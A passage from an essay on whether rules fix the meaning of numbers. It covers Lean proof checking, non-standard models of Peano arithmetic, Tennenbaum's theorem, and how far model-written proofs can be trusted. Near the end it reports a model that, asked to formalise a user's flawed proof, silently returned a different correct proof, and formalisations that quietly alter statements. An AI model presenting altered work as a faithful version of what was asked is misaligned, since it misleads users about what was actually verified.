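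As with long sums handed over to code, such success wouldn't show that the model can count or add unaided. It also wouldn't refute the formal-game view, since Thomae could say that the numerals in a command are pieces in a game and that the operating system connects them with files. Patching could at least test whether the model's bare sums and its actions are connected. Researchers could find the state that stands for 13 when the model completes "23 − 10 =", replace it with a state for 12 while the model is dealing with the folder, and see whether the model deletes twelve files.

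## Machine-checked proofs and the limits of formal rules

A command to delete thirteen files works because programmers designed the software to do something with "13". Models also send text to programs that only report whether the text obeys a set of rules. One example is the kernel of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. The kernel is a fairly small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules.

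### Thomae's game with a referee

Lean defines the natural numbers by starting from 0 and taking the next number, an operation written "succ", so its two rules for addition are the familiar a + 0 = a and a + succ b = succ (a + b). To prove that 5 + 7 = 12, a model can write

```
example : 5 + 7 = 12 := rfl
```

The statement comes before ":=" and the proof after it. The proof here is "rfl", short for reflexivity, which proves an equation when both sides work out to the same thing. Applying the second addition rule seven times turns 5 + 7 into 5 + 0 with seven succs in front. The first rule then turns 5 + 0 into 5, and seven steps up from 5 is 12. In practice, the kernel saves time by adding written numerals with ordinary computer arithmetic. If the model writes 13 instead of 12, Lean returns an error.

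A statement about every number needs a different kind of proof. The rules give a + 0 = a immediately, but they don't give 0 + n = n, because they work on the second number. A model could prove it like this:

```
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus n)
```

"∀ n : Nat" means "for every natural number n". The second line proves the case for 0. The third proves the case for n + 1 and may use the result for n, which "zero_plus n" supplies. By the second rule for addition, 0 + succ n is succ (0 + n), so the model has to prove that succ (0 + n) = succ n. Applying succ to both sides of 0 + n = n gives this result. Lean checks that the two cases cover all the natural numbers, that the proof for each number relies only on the proof for the number before it, and that every expression has the form its rule requires.

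Lean's proof checking is the closest existing case to Thomae's game. The check doesn't involve fingers or apples, and Lean would accept the same proof if somebody renamed "Nat" and "succ" throughout. Its rules are also more carefully stated than Thomae's. Lean's version of the law from which Frege derived 3 = 4 applies only when the divisor isn't 0. Frege's players could write "2" for "3 − 5", but in Lean they have to write "0", a value chosen by convention because Lean's natural numbers don't include negative ones.

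Lean is good at establishing that a theorem follows from its axioms, which is what Landsman and Singh think can be true about a theorem, but it is less informative about the model. A model typically writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises the proof until Lean accepts it. The kernel guarantees that every step is legal, but not that the model made the step because the rule allowed it. Similarly, someone who has never learned the rules of chess will play a legal game on a program that blocks illegal moves. However, nobody would find a long proof by choosing steps at random.

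### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from a test in which the model tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

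Mathematicians have had to judge the rest by reading them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. At the end of November, the share with Lean versions was still about 42%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

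Lean would normally reject an argument broken by a sign error. But even when it accepts a proof, that does not fully settle what the proof is about.

### Numbers after all the numbers

Logicians usually state the rules of arithmetic as Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms include the two rules for addition, similar rules for multiplication, and an induction axiom for every property expressible in its language. The induction axiom for a property is that if 0 has it, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA is a first-order theory, so its axioms can generalize over numbers but not over properties of numbers.

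The ordinary numbers make all these axioms true, but so do other structures. To see why, add a new name, c, and the endless list of axioms

c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2, c ≠ 3, …

Any finite selection from this list is true of the ordinary numbers, since c can stand for a number the selection doesn't mention. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, if every finite selection from a set of axioms has a model (a structure in which the axioms are true), the whole set has one. This is because axioms without a model would lead to a contradiction, and a proof of the contradiction, being finite, could use only finitely many of them. So PA has a model in which c is none of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

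In such a non-standard model, c comes after every ordinary number. It has neighbours, c − 1 and c + 1, and it is even or odd, because PA proves that every number is. But nobody could count down from c to 0. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) proves that the countable non-standard models alone, whose members can be labelled with the ordinary numerals, are as numerous as the real numbers.

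The extra numbers don't help Kripke's sceptic with 68 + 57, because PA proves that the answer is 125, so it is 125 in every model. But they do affect what "every number" covers. Kurt Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, it can't prove a certain arithmetical sentence that expresses PA's consistency. This sentence is false in some non-standard models, because one of the extra numbers satisfies the formula for being the code of a proof of a contradiction. We take the sentence to be about the ordinary numbers, and true. Someone who thinks that the rules alone give it this content has to explain how the rules exclude the extra numbers.

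### Tennenbaum's theorem

One answer is that we can add. In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no countable non-standard model of PA has computable addition. However one labels the members of such a model, no program can take the labels of two members and always return the label of their sum.

The proof shows that a program for adding in such a model would solve a problem that no program can solve. Proofs such as the one in *Tennenbaum's Theorem* (Smith 2014) rely on two sets of numbers that no program can separate. If every computer program is given a number, one set contains the numbers of the programs that print 0 and stop, and the other contains the numbers of those that print 1 and stop. No program can sort all the numbers into two bins so that the first set is entirely in one bin and the second entirely in the other.

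Let pₙ be the nth prime. PA proves that for every k there is a number c such that, for each n below k, pₙ divides c exactly when program n prints 0 and stops within k steps. This also holds when k is one of the extra numbers. An extra k is larger than the number of steps any program takes before it stops, so the prime divisors of the matching c separate the two groups. If addition were computable, a program could test whether pₙ divides c by trying each member of the model in turn, adding up pₙ copies of it, and checking whether the result was c or fell short of c by less than pₙ. One of the members must pass, so the search would always end, and the program could sort all the numbers. Since that is impossible, no program can compute the model's addition.

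In *Computational Structuralism* (2005), Halbach and Horsten use the theorem to explain how arithmetic comes to be about a single structure. On their account, the intended models are systems of notation that satisfy the Peano axioms and on which addition and multiplication are computable. Horsten later described the idea, in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, as a combination of what we assert about the numbers and what we can compute. This account is based on use, but the use is calculation and doesn't require counting objects. It fixes the structure of the natural numbers rather than any particular objects, so it doesn't decide between the different sets that Benacerraf's two children take the numbers to be.

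Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, reply that if there was ever a problem about how we grasp the ordinary numbers, the theorem doesn't solve it. The blog post *That Does Not Compute* (2012) summarises their imagined exchange with a doubter called Thoralf. He asks what a computation is, and we say it is a finite series of steps. He asks what "finite" means, and we say the number of steps is an ordinary natural number. He then asks which numbers are the ordinary ones.

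Thoralf can reply that a non-standard model has its own version of "finite", on which a non-standard number of steps counts as finite. By that standard, the model's addition is computable too. If he let us use "finite" in the ordinary sense, we wouldn't need Tennenbaum's theorem, because we could define the ordinary numbers as those with only finitely many numbers below them.

A defender could answer that people only have to compute, and don't need a definition of "computable" to do it, just as a child can add without one. This removes the circularity, but to say that the child's addition is computable for all numerals, we have to say how her procedure would continue, which is what Kripke's sceptic asked about Anna. So the theorem seems to support only the conditional conclusion that if our practice fixes the sum of every pair of numerals, it also excludes the extra numbers.

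The theorem also depends on which operations one treats as basic. Maia (2026), in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem*, describes a theory that Fedor Pakhomov constructed in 2022. It is PA in a different vocabulary, in the sense that each theory can define the other's signs, but it has a computable non-standard model. Halbach and Horsten therefore need a reason to require that people can compute addition rather than some other operation. The obvious reason is that people do add, but this is a fact about their practice, not about the axioms.

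### Can Lean's rules exclude the extra numbers?

Lean's rules are stronger than PA. They belong to a type theory, in which every expression has a type, such as "natural number" or "property of natural numbers", and "every" can cover properties as well as numbers. Lean therefore needs only one principle of induction for all properties of numbers. With it, one can prove that any two systems with a zero, a successor operation and this kind of induction have the same structure, which seems to rule out extra numbers.

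But we can also add c to Lean as a natural number, with the same assumptions that it isn't 0, isn't 1, and so on. Any derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these assumptions, and an ordinary number could satisfy those. So if Lean's rules are consistent, they remain consistent with c. On some interpretations of the rules, "Nat" includes extra numbers and "every property" doesn't include the property of being an ordinary number. The theorem about structure holds on these interpretations too, because both of the systems it compares contain the extra numbers.

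Hermes and Kirst (2023), in *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, work in a system where every definable function is computable. This lets them prove versions of Tennenbaum's theorem, and check them by machine, without spelling out how programs run. But the proof that these functions are computable comes from outside the system, so Thoralf can ask his question there. Their approach also doesn't carry over directly to Lean, because mathematicians who use Lean often define things that no program could compute.

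Lean therefore changes how much people can prove about the numbers and makes it very clear when they have proved it, but it doesn't determine what its symbols mean.

### The 1,389th line

Mathematicians who rely on a model's proofs may also wonder whether the model uses mathematical symbols as they do. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that no record of success could show that it does. A model learns from finitely many examples, so it could always differ from us in new cases. For example, it might have learned an operation that makes 2 + 2 equal 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it equals 5.

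Tanswell and Berg ask whether a model's past reliability entitles us to trust its next proof. They think it makes the proof's correctness very probable at best. They compare this with the Miller–Rabin test, which can make it as probable as we like that a large number is prime but doesn't prove it. They don't address what makes an answer right, and even assume that models don't follow rules.

Human mathematicians have also learned from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge and are easy to correct when they do. Models already behave in strange and unpredictable ways, so the possibility that they diverge is a practical concern rather than general philosophical skepticism.

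Llama-3.2-1B's collapse on sixteen-digit sums is a good example of the kind of failure that worries Tanswell and Berg. But this reply makes their argument depend on how models have behaved, and they also say it would hold however reliable models became. If a model's answers matched mathematicians' answers for many years, experience would no longer be a reason to treat it differently from a mathematician. Mathematicians' shared biology would still be a reason, and so to some extent would their shared culture, though a model trained on their writing has absorbed part of that culture. The argument is therefore stronger against models with a history of odd errors than against every possible model.

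They also doubt that human checking can make up for the problem. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the creative work and a person watches for errors. People are bad at watching for rare errors, so the task gets harder as models improve. Referees also know where human authors tend to slip, but a model may make a mistake where no competent mathematician would. This is plausible, but experts found the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts within about a day.

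### Whose statement did Lean check?

Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who thinks that a model's unreliability doesn't matter if it writes formal proofs of "theorems we have already stated", because Lean's kernel checks them. Tanswell and Berg object that a model often has to translate an informal proof into Lean first, a step called autoformalisation. Lean may then reject the result because of a fault in the translation, or accept it even though the model has added an assumption or proved something trivial that no longer corresponds to the theorem.

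The objection doesn't affect the case Ringer describes. If a model uses its deviant "+" on the 1,389th line of a Lean proof, the kernel applies the same two rules there as everywhere else, and rejects 2 + 2 = 5. Nobody has to know what the model meant by "+". Tanswell and Berg add that formal proofs are hard for people to check, but to know what Lean has verified, one mainly has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra axioms. According to Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. The theorem itself takes one:

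```
∀ n a b c : Nat, n > 2 → a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Anyone who can read the notation can compare this with what Fermat claimed.

Most statements in current research depend on many more definitions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for a solution and has specified what would count as one. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports finding no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proof matched the institute's.

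Bastounis and colleagues then compared the paper with the Lean code. In one step, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of another function than the result contains, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. In another, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues don't say whether the paper is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof can therefore be good evidence for the theorem without being good evidence for the paper's argument.

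Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, but the user's argument was still wrong.

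The statement can change as well. If a model has to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "prime" for "odd", Lean will accept a proof of the new statement, which is also true. Bastounis and colleagues give a subtler case, which starts from the equation

x₁ + x₂ − n = 0

and asks for the least natural number n for which it has no solution in natural numbers. There isn't one, since x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always works. But Lean's operation for finding the least member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A model can therefore define this "number" in Lean and prove theorems about it, though the informal description picks out nothing.

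They also argue that no program could always detect such cases, even if it could solve Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will stop. Mathematicians can't settle every case either. But this result is about all possible definitions, so it doesn't show that anyone will have trouble with a particular statement. Their practical evidence is more worrying. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who examined them found none without a fatal error.

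A formalist can say that we judge whether a formal statement matches an informal one by comparing two games. Mathematicians writing in English may go from "n is odd" to "n + 1 is even", but in Lean nobody can go from "n is prime" to "n + 1 is even", because 2 is prime. So "n is prime" in Lean doesn't match "n is odd" in English, since they have different roles in their games. This account works well when the intended statement comes from mathematics.

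Proof checking works less well when a statement is about something outside mathematics. Lean accepts "3 − 5 = 0" because it treats the numerals as natural numbers by default. Zero is the right number of eggs left on the shelf when a shop has three and customers ask for five, but a bank account with three dollars in it has a balance of −2 after the bank takes out five. Lean has consistent rules for both kinds of subtraction and can check proofs about either. A programmer who wants to verify the shop's or the bank's software has to choose between them based on what the numbers represent.
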